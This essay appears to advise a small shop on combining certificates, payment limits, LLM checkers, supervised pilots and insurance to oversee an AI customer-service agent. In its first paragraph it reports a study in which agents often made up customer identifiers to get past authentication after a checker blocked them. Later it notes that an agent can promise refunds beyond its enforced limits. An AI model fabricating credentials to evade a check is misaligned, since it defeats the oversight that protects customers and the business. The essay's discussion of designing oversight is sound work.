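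The kind of limit matters. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check each action an agent proposed in the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. The checker blocked actions in up to 94% of conversations (the abstract gives this as a share of improper actions), but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a rejection, they found an acceptable way to finish at most 21% of the time, and hardly ever in the complex retail tasks. Agents often made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication step.

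Both models were small, and the same model acted as agent and checker. The checker also let the last proposal through after three attempts. So the experiment isn't evidence against a payment tool whose code rejects a bad action every time. It does show that blocking bad actions doesn't ensure that the work gets done. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) draws this lesson from it but still recommends monitoring agents while they run, because nobody can check a plan in advance if the agent makes it up as it goes.

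Even a hard limit covers only the actions that the software enforcing it can check. *Agentao* (2026), which describes such software, acknowledges that outside tools may have side effects beyond the software's control. The shop's payment tool will reject a $500 refund, but the agent can still promise one to a customer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses whether a business is bound by such a promise. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, this depends on what the business led customers to believe the bot could do, not on what it had privately allowed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement fares.

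In a supervised pilot, the shop's own customers supply the tasks, which addresses the premise that a laboratory can do least about. If the owner reviews the agent's first 300 decisions and finds 15 wrong, she can estimate its success rate at 95%, plus or minus 2.5 points. The laboratory needed 2,000 runs for the same precision, and its customers were invented. At three minutes per decision, the review would take her 15 hours.

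She won't learn much from the test about rare disasters, or about the Christmas rush if she runs it in May. She may also get worse at reviewing the agent's decisions as the weeks go by. The World Economic Forum's guide warns that tired or overtrusting supervisors can approve whatever the agent proposes, and suggests rotating them and giving them cases with known answers. For example, she could add ten decisions she knows are wrong to the pile and count how many her employee catches.

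Insurance replaces an uncertain large loss with a certain small one. It doesn't improve the agent, except through any pressure the insurer puts on vendors and certifiers. It is worth buying if the agent might expose thousands of customers' details, but not for regular $40 mistakes, which the shop would pay for through the premium. Insurers need data to set a fair price, and Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often supervisors reject an agent's actions could help, so a pilot may be useful to the insurer as well as to the shop.

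### How the shop could combine them

Certificates are the cheapest of these for a buyer, because many shops can share the cost of one set of tests. The owner could start with them and rule out every agent that does badly on the types of request she gets most. She would then set limits in the payment tool: $100 per payment, one refund per order, and a daily total that, once reached, stops all payments until someone has reviewed them. A one-page safety case would show her what these limits don't cover. Her vendor or trade association could supply a template.

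During the pilot, the agent would at first only recommend decisions. Once it had met a standard she set beforehand, it could pay refunds of up to $20 by itself, and later up to $100. After that, an employee would keep reviewing a random sample of its decisions, and insurance would cover any remaining large losses. The World Economic Forum recommends expanding an agent's authority on the basis of evidence, and Reid and colleagues' staged testing follows the same principle.

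These measures are only partly independent. The laboratory may test the agent against the written returns policy, and the employee may use the same policy to approve the agent's decisions. If the policy contains a mistake, both checks could miss it, so agreement between the certificate and the pilot would be weaker evidence than it looks. The owner should compare some of the decisions with what she wants, not just with the policy.

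The combination also has to allow for updates. If the vendor changes the model, the limits in the payment tool still work, but the certificate lapses and the pilot's results apply only to the old version. The owner can then go back to having the agent only recommend decisions until the new version has been certified and piloted.
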